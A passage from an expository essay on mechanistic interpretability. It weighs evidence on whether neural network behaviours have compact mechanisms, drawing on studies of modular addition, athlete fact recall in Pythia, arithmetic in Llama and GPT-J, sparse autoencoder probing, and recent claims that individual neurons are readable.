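A computation can involve almost every neuron in a layer and still have a short description. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Grokking Can Be Steered* with networks that add modulo 31. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger learning signals than others, and those with weak signals end up nearly unused. The researchers trained matching networks from the same starting weights and data, but made the signal equally large for every neuron in the first hidden layer.

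They then estimated how many neurons each network used, based on how evenly it spread its outgoing weights. The ordinary networks used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons, and the modified ones about 254. In layers of 2,048 neurons, the figures were 332 and 2,046. Accuracy on new sums was 99.8 per cent in the ordinary networks and 97.6 per cent in the modified ones.

Both kinds of network used the same algorithm, based on angles around circles. For each, Sager and colleagues fitted a trigonometric function to the scores, and this function alone gave the right answer to every sum they had held back from training. If "compact" meant at most 200 neurons, the ordinary network would be compact and the modified one would not, although one short formula describes both. A network can therefore have a compact mechanism at a higher level even if it has no small circuit of neurons.

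The number of neurons still matters for some purposes. The modified networks were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random, while the ordinary ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast. This fits the view of Williams and colleagues that the best level of description depends on the purpose.

Causal abstraction, the method of matching an algorithm's variables to parts of a network's hidden state, provides a way to test a higher-level description. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, S, the sum of the first two numbers. The test goes as follows:

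1. Choose the part of the hidden state that is supposed to hold S. It can be a direction that runs across thousands of neurons.
2. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, where S is 9, and save that part of the state.
3. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and replace that part with the saved value.
4. Check the output. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12, while an unaltered run would give 6.

If the prediction holds for many pairs of inputs, including new ones, this part of the state plays the role of S. Two networks could both pass this test with S stored in different places, and the researcher could then say they implement the same algorithm in different ways.

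Passing a causal abstraction test is weak evidence that a network implements an algorithm if the translation between the two is unrestricted. Even with limits on the translation, more than one algorithm may pass, as in the small XOR networks of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Failing the test rules out only the proposed algorithm, under the translations the researcher allowed. Causal abstraction can therefore refute a claim that no compact mechanism exists by confirming a compact high-level one, but it can't prove such a claim, because researchers can test only the algorithms they have thought of.

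Researchers have also found high-level mechanisms in larger models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the model reuses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times, rather than having a separate procedure for each. The mechanism is made up of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Someone who studied only questions about months could easily miss how general it is. The paper also cautions that "a mechanism" suggests a single self-contained unit, when here several parts interact.

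### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists also have to choose a level of description. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

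"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" mapped the connections between transistors in a chip running video games, looked for patterns in their activity, and disabled them one at a time. Some transistors were essential for one game but not the others. Each transistor performs a simple operation that has nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The methods found plenty of structure in the data, but did not recover the chip's known organisation into parts such as registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which operates on them.

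The chip served as a positive control because it had a compact description at the level of registers and arithmetic. The methods didn't find that description, even with complete data on the transistors. If the same methods find no compact description of a brain or a neural network, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

However, the study doesn't imply that brains or neural networks are organised as tidily as the chip. Engineers designed the chip in separate modules so that they could build and check it, whereas training doesn't require a network to be modular. The failure also doesn't extend to every method. Three games are a crude set of behaviours, whereas interpretability researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, and can test a proposed algorithm directly by swapping internal states.

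### Explaining the training instead of the network

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about many kinds of object. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers may be looking for the compact description in the wrong place, because such a network is far easier to understand through the code that produces it than through its weights. They conjecture that the same is true of brains.

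*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* develops a related programme. It describes a learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. It notes that researchers can inspect all four and record every weight throughout training, but the four interact in complicated ways. The proposed theory would predict broad statistics of training and of the finished network, deliberately leaving out much of the detail. It would complement mechanistic interpretability as physics complements biology.

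In the studies of modular addition, the type of attention influences whether a network's outputs follow the clock or the pizza formula, and the learning rule determines how many neurons take part. These findings help explain why a network acquired one mechanism and not another, but they don't give the steps by which it gets from 10 and 3 to 1. AlphaZero's short training program has the same limitation.

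The training description is also less compact than the code alone, because a full description has to include the data, which may take up more space than the weights. For object recognition, much of what the network learns probably comes from details of its training images that no short rule would generate.

Lillicrap and Kording's conjecture is therefore a reason to start with a lower probability that a compact mechanism exists, at least for behaviours that depend on a lot of learned detail, but it isn't evidence that a particular network lacks one. The networks that learned modular addition had a short training program and, in the cases researchers could explain, also had a compact mechanism.

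## Searches that found no compact mechanism

Several well-known searches for compact mechanisms in language models found none. They ended in different ways, and not all of them are evidence that no such mechanism exists.

| Outcome | What the researchers have at the end | Bearing on whether a compact mechanism exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | A list of rejected hypotheses | Evidence of absence, but only as strong as the search was sensitive |
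| A large, diffuse circuit | Parts that carry the behaviour but are too many to read | Evidence against a small circuit in those units, though a shorter description may exist at a higher level |
| Many small heuristics | Readable parts that each cover some of the inputs | Depends on whether a short rule covers them all |
| A tool that loses to a baseline | A score on a practical task | Very little, because the tool may be at fault |

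### How Pythia recalls an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team tried to work out how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and covered 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. The team chose this task because it is close to pure memorisation. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help to guess what George Brett plays.

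The team worked out the general structure of the circuit. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the first name to the surname's token, five MLP layers turn the two names into information about the person, and later attention heads extract the sport. On their own, the five MLP layers gave the right sport 86 per cent of the time on a filtered set of names. But the team could not explain how the roughly 50,000 neurons in those layers produce the answer.

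The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons recognise full names. Such a neuron would be active only for the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan", and would then supply everything the model knows about him. The team tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all of them failed:

- The five layers should not need one another's output. In fact, ablating the connections between them did significant damage, especially for connections from the earliest of the five.
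- The same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. The team tested nine facts and found that a neuron's importance for one was almost unrelated to its importance for another. The only moderate correlation was between two facts that were both years.
- The neurons that feed the answer should combine the two names themselves. In most of them, earlier layers had already done much of the combining.

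For the third test, the team needed a measure of how far a neuron responds to the combination and not just to each name. If A is the neuron's average activation, the measure is

A(Michael Jordan) − A(Michael, other surname) − A(other first name, Jordan) + A(neither name).

A neuron that adds one unit for each name scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while one that is active only for the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In the median neuron, only about 23 per cent of the total came from the neuron's own activation function.

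If a neuron adds a signal for each name and responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because the two pairs contain the same four names. The team's next hypothesis addressed this problem by proposing that the early layers scramble each full name into a distinctive code, which later layers look up. If so, a probe should be unable to read an athlete's sport from the scrambling layers. But the probe's accuracy on athletes it had not seen rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, which ruled out pure scrambling. The early layers did partly break up the additive structure, so a mixed version may be true, but the team found it extremely hard to test.

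Some of the computation was concentrated in one neuron in layer 5. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, the neuron was more active for the baseball player 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its output with its mean raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, part of its role was to amplify information that earlier layers had already produced, so it doesn't explain where that information came from.

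### Does a lookup table have a mechanism?

The Google DeepMind team stopped after six or seven person-months. Elsewhere in the series, the researchers argued that they should have expected to fail, because in a pure memorisation task no feature available to the model is both general and useful. If there were one, people could use it to make good guesses about new cases, and the task wouldn't be pure memorisation. For example, "the first name is George" is true of many athletes but doesn't help to predict their sport, while "this is LeBron James" identifies the sport but applies to only one person.

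The steps between the names and the answer therefore have nothing general to represent. A neuron's activation might be 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on through the list. The neuron is then a small lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of such tables. The researchers argued that the neurons have no other interpretation in pure memorisation, which rules out a circuit of readable steps.

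This argument doesn't fully apply to their own case. They acknowledged that the surname alone gives some information about the sport, and that the model may use clues such as a name's cultural origin. If so, the model recalls sports through memorisation and some rules of thumb, which could have readable mechanisms.

A mechanism with a long description can still be readable. An arbitrary assignment of 1,500 athletes to three sports takes about 2,400 bits to describe, but a network that stored it with one neuron per athlete would be easy to read. The researchers accepted that the storage might be organised in some other way, for example with each neuron making a weak, independent prediction and the network adding up the predictions. They didn't know how to search such possibilities efficiently, because each time they ruled out one hypothesis, similar ones remained.

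The team also trained toy networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, and found these networks no easier to interpret. This result is equally consistent with memorisation leaving no interpretable structure and with the search missing structure that was there.

Other researchers have since tried to write the weights of such toy networks by hand. In one scheme, each label has its own set of neurons, and the weights keep those neurons silent for every fact with that label. Each active neuron lowers the score of its own label, so the right label keeps the highest score. At 90 per cent accuracy, such a network stores about a tenth as many facts as a trained network of the same size. Nobody has shown that trained networks use anything similar, but the scheme shows that pure memorisation can have a readable organisation. It could also provide positive controls for searches like the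 one in Pythia.

*Fact Finding* is therefore moderate evidence that one step of one behaviour has no small, readable circuit of neurons. It is much weaker evidence about units other than neurons. The team had not tried sparse autoencoders, but doubted they would help because they describe what a layer represents, not how its weights compute it.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a mechanism with thousands of parts. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers,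 or 3,200 in total, were enough for each operation.

The researchers then looked at which prompts activated each neuron. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of those answers. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. The researchers compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts that fit a simple rule, and matched 91 per cent of the neurons to at least one type of rule. Ablating all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on other prompts.

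Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They noted that they had chosen the types of heuristic themselves, so they might have imposed human categories on the models.

A few heuristics together can nearly determine the answer, though no single one can. For 226 − 68, the rule for answers from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, and a rule for answers ending in 8 would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178. If the rules fit together in a regular way, a short account of the whole may exist even though each neuron covers only a fragment. Classifying neurons one at a time doesn't show whether the rules fit together this way.

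### Addition on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found this kind of regularity in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They describe a number *a* with nine values: *a* itself and its coordinates on four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test this description in GPT-J, they took a prompt with a different first number and replaced the model's internal state for that number with the state that the nine values predict for *a*. This raised the logit of the answer for *a* by up to 7.21. Substituting the true state for *a* raised it by up to 8.34, and substituting a state built from nine principal components raised it by up to 6.13.

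At the last token, the same nine-value description of the sum a + b fitted GPT-J's state well. About 1 per cent of the model's neurons (4,587) were enough to complete 80 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly three-quarters of that performance. This circuit is too large to call compact, but a single formula describes most of the input to its neurons.

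The two studies are compatible because Nikankin and colleagues described individual neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark described a pattern that many of those neurons share. For example, a neuron whose input follows a wave with a period of 10 looks, on its own, like a rule about last digits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the circles for a and b into the circles for a + b. They suggest the models rotate one by the other, as in the clock algorithm found in small networks. But the clock and pizza algorithms differ at this step, so the evidence is stronger for the circles than for the rotation. They also acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

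*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) re-examined Llama 3.1 8B and found 28 neurons that write to the circles, in a layer where the model combines the two numbers being added. These neurons make up about 0.2 per cent of the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero left accuracy at 86 per cent.

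The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period. In the period-5 group, for example, each neuron's output acts as an arrow on a circle with five positions, and the arrows add up to one that points to the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 5. The remaining errors came mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the researchers think they missed some neurons with long periods.

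These 28 neurons perform part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, and a person can interpret them. They are not a full circuit for addition, because the researchers left the other layers running. Their number can't be compared directly with the 3,200 neurons in the earlier study, which covered 16 layers.

Other studies have found parallel pathways. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a 2024 study found that MLP layers estimate the size of an answer while attention layers compute remainders. Later work found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token. Describing several pathways takes longer than describing a single formula, but each pathway can still be compact.

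Finding waves in a model's representation of numbers doesn't establish how the model adds. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the waves appear in every language model it examined, but that only some models arrange numbers so that a linear classifier can separate them by remainder. Whether a model does so depends on its training data, architecture, tokeniser and optimiser. How the problem is presented also matters. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a circuit that handled simple text prompts failed on word problems and code.

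*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* is thus good evidence that these models have no small circuit of neurons for arithmetic, but it doesn't rule out a compact mechanism in other units. Later work found much of such a mechanism for addition. Whether one exists for other operations is less settled. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark's nine values did worse than nine principal components on multiplication by 1.5 and on division with the remainder dropped, which suggests that the model uses some further structure for those operations.

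### When a sparse autoencoder loses to a simpler method

Researchers sometimes cite the poor performance of sparse autoencoders as evidence that models have no readable parts. The best-known example is *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tried to detect harmful requests from the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. Some requests included jailbreaks, additions meant to get round a model's safety training. The team trained the detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones.

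The baseline was a linear probe, which uses a single direction in the activations. It scored 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe restricted to one sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples well. A probe with about 20 features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but its performance fell on the new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

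Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. The autoencoder may learn the relevant concepts badly or miss some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so a probe is no more likely to rely on the real ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be a reason to doubt that a small set of features could ever be enough to detect harmful intent.

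The linear probe's success also weakens the case for treating the result as evidence of absence, since a single direction identified harmful requests almost perfectly. The experiment didn't test whether the model uses that direction to decide how to respond, so it doesn't show that the direction is a mechanism. The study compared two ways of reading information from a model and did not search for the computation behind a behaviour.

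In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison, testing probes built on sparse autoencoder features against ordinary probes across many datasets. They looked for conditions that should favour sparse autoencoders, but the feature-based probes did not consistently beat the ordinary ones. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that early results repeatedly looked promising until they found a stronger baseline. They caution that sparse autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks.

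Smith and colleagues did find one use for the features, which was spotting a flaw in their data. An early version of their probe relied on a feature for question marks, and from this they learned that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. They also mention a study of biology-related misuse in which sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage. Their own results contributed to the team's decision to lower the priority of this research, but they say it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems with the method from fixable ones.

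### What the autoencoder leaves out

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses "dark matter" to mean the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers searching for circuits of features could ignore this part if it were only noise.

Smith and colleagues tested this indirectly by training linear probes on the rebuilt activations. On prompts like those in training, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations, but on the new jailbreaks they scored 0.048 lower. After further training on chat data, the gap on the jailbreaks was still 0.039. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, so a test on familiar prompts would have missed the problem.

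This weakens any claim of absence based on features. If a behaviour depends on information in the residue, no set of the dictionary's features will reproduce it closely, however large the set. The missing information may belong to features that a larger or better dictionary would contain, or it may have no sparse description at all. Only the second possibility would count against a compact mechanism made of features. There is also independent reason to suspect the tool, because autoencoder features poorly matched the known true units in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model.

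### The argument from size

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give a more general reason to expect that compact mechanisms are absent. Their AI Frontiers essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compares AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists don't try to explain molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation were possible, the model could probably have been far smaller.

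They also argue that any summary leaves out rare cases, where the risks often are. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

This argument is persuasive about whole models, because a kilobyte is a billionth of a terabyte and we shouldn't expect a paragraph to capture everything a large model can do. But an absence claim is about one behaviour on stated inputs, and a narrow behaviour can have a compact mechanism even if the whole model has no compact description. If a model had a million unrelated behaviours, each with a one-kilobyte explanation, explaining all of them would take a gigabyte, far more than anyone could absorb.

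The point about smaller models has the same limit. If a model's method of adding two numbers has a short explanation, someone could build a much smaller device that adds, such as a pocket calculator. The language model is large because it does many other things, so its size is weak evidence of how complicated its addition is.

The argument is stronger for broad behaviours, such as recognising pedestrians or harmful requests in any form. Rare cases are part of these behaviours, so a circuit that reproduces 95 per cent of the behaviour on average could still fail on most of the rare cases. This is a good reason to start with a low probability that such behaviours have a compact mechanism, but it can't replace a search.

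Hendrycks and Hiscott add that more than a decade of research has produced almost no practical returns. Many of their examples are tools that failed, such as the image maps that look much the same for a network with random weights. Like the results on sparse autoencoders, these failures are mainly evidence about the methods. Another example is more relevant to whether compact mechanisms exist. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of components that seemed to carry out a task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model were probably involved. The researchers had found a small mechanism for one format, but not for the whole task.

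Hendrycks and Hiscott don't reject every short description of a model. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and report that researchers have used such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack. If a few of these patterns can predict and control a behaviour, part of the explanation may be compact at the level of patterns, even if no small group of neurons produces the behaviour.

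## Cases where a negative verdict was reopened

By about 2023, many interpretability researchers had concluded that single neurons are mostly unreadable, so they moved to learned features. In 2026, several groups challenged that conclusion. Other researchers changed the model instead of the search, either training it from the start to have small circuits or adapting it afterwards. Both kinds of work found simple structure where earlier searches had found little, but much of it was in models the earlier searches had not examined.

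### How neurons came to look unreadable

The first evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Its most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into several neurons that otherwise detected dogs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that he and Chris Olah thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

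Early results on language models were no better. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project he had started used language models to explain neurons automatically and found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

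A score of 0 could mean that a neuron has no simple role or that the rater failed to see it. Bricken and colleagues had a partial control for this. They found learned features from the same layer far easier to interpret than its neurons, so their method could recognise some interpretable units. But the 512 neurons in that layer perform all of the model's MLP computation, so each may combine more roles than usual.

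The superposition hypothesis made the negative verdict on individual neurons look permanent. If a network combines unrelated concepts in one neuron only because they don't interfere with each other, many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so what a neuron responds to reveals almost nothing about how the network works. Studying neurons more closely would not help then, so researchers trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts first.

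### A second look at the image model

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, published his essay in October 2026 and calls it a working hypothesis. He argues that flaws in InceptionV1's architecture made its later layers overflow, and that weak interpretability tools made those layers look incoherent. When he trained a version with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

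He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of space causes superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

This is good evidence against superposition in these networks, because the two explanations predict different results. It doesn't show that the original InceptionV1 was readable, since the improved version is a different model. For the original architecture, Cammarata re-examined the neurons and reports that nothing later in the network uses the supposed car signal from the dog neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit of the same shape. When he retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons as they developed, he found that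 they had grown into neighbouring concepts.

He calls this pattern recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated.

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detected a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. This explanation needs a further test, because researchers who look for a common element after the fact can usually find one. If it is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes in pictures without cats or cars, and respond less to cat faces and cars in which the V is hidden.

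Neurons could be hard to interpret even if superposition is the wrong explanation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can respond to unrelated things. In the simplest, the network has enough neurons for its features but doesn't align each feature with a single neuron. For example, if one neuron computes x + y and another computes x − y, the two neurons store two features without superposition, but each neuron responds to both features.

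### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Cammarata also gives figures for the language model Qwen3-32B. In recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs have opposite effects on the residual stream. He calls each sign of a neuron a pole. From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones, and about 7 per cent have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

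The estimate depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds to the Titanic, for example, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Counting weaker activations therefore tends to give each neuron more related jobs. The auditing tool also wrongly listed some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated, because it looked only at earlier text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata warns against treating any single score as precise.

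The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent come from different models, tools and standards, so the change between them does not measure progress in reading neurons. To find out how much each difference contributed, researchers would have to apply the new audit to the 2023 models and the old one to Qwen3-32B.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, found another reason why neurons can look more mixed than they are. It examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the Gospel writer John and John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, but an automated description based on when it activates did not mention the name. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at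 once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts, which the *Fact Finding* team had failed to explain. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They therefore see facts as spread across many neurons but still interpretable. This weakens the broad conclusion that neurons involved in recall have no interpretation, but it doesn't overturn the narrower result about athletes, because knowing that a neuron represents a related concept doesn't explain how the model gets from a particular name to a particular sport.

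Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects models to compress features in the residual stream, where the need for space is much greater, but not in their MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. One piece of evidence is that Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers can read neurons directly but may still need learned features for the residual stream.

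### Ablating 92 per cent of the activations

Goodfire published its technical results in November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The researchers tested whether neurons are sparse, whether each has only a few roles, and whether a short description can predict its activity.

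The first test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent.

A small rise in average loss can still hide serious damage to rare behaviours. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the average loss is 2 per token, a rise of 2.9 per cent adds 0.058. If that increase fell evenly on one token in a hundred, and the rest were unaffected, the model would give each of those tokens about 1/330 of its former probability. The average alone can't distinguish this from slight damage everywhere.

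For the second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these small circuits into modes, each representing one computational role. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. When a model used a description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation reversed 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron that the researchers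 were able to reverse.

The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A neuron for Colorado is easy to tell from one for cookery, but a useful description should also separate Colorado from Utah. Even at that accuracy, most flagged passages can be false positives when a neuron is rarely active. If it is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of both active and inactive passages, only about 2 per cent of the passages the judge flags will strongly activate the neuron.

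The simulation is better evidence because it tests whether the description can replace the neuron inside the model. But it covers only one neuron at a time, and only when that neuron is strongly active. Errors could build up if researchers replaced thousands of neurons with descriptions at once, as errors did when Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices in a much smaller network.

### The objections

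The essay had a very warm reception. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised it.

Several researchers were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings is understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

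Potts's first complaint was fair in October, when the figures for language models were preliminary estimates, but it lost some force three weeks later, when Tigges and colleagues published their tests. Hilton's figure of 0.01 per cent is compatible with the estimate that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, because a researcher can know what a part responds to without knowing how the parts together produce an answer. ARC sets a demanding standard for understanding and has not yet fully understood a model with 432 parameters by that standard.

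inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim of sparsity on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. The larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and the largest model, while the number rose about twentyfold.

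| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

For someone who wants a small explanation, the number of neurons matters more than the share, because nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for one token, even if each has a label. But these counts are for predicting text in general, so a narrow behaviour might need far fewer.

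inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's test left one part of the model untouched, a shared expert that is active on every token. Once that expert is included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8. If researchers rank all the neurons together, 12 per cent is enough. The result is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them. In two other MoE models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not hold for the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

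Another objection concerns the text researchers use to test their descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability matters most for unexpected behaviour, so an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The suggested tests include nonsense, jailbreaks, rare tokens that provoke strange responses, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. A simple standard would be whether the explanation reveals more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does.

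Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons help an auditor discover behaviours that were trained into a model and that reading ordinary prompts may not reveal. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. This comparison, like similar results for sparse autoencoders, has little bearing on whether a behaviour has a compact mechanism.

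### Why readable neurons are not yet a mechanism

The 2023 and 2026 scores both rate neurons one at a time, so the 2023 scores never showed that any behaviour lacks a compact mechanism, and the 2026 scores don't show that a behaviour has one. Showing that would also require identifying which neurons take part and how they act on one another, and finding that the mechanism is small. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

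In research on arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues could interpret most of the important neurons individually, but most of the explanation of how those neurons work together came from later studies of groups of neurons.

The Goodfire studies also cover only MLP neurons, while the published Mary-and-John circuit consists entirely of attention heads. Someone could label every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small and still not know how the model moves a name from one place to another.

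Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. This removes one of the main reasons for excluding neurons from a search. A researcher who searched only learned features because they assumed neurons were hopeless, and found no small circuit, now has more reason to think one might exist among neurons.

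### Training a model to have small circuits

Researchers can avoid large circuits by training a model that can't easily form them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

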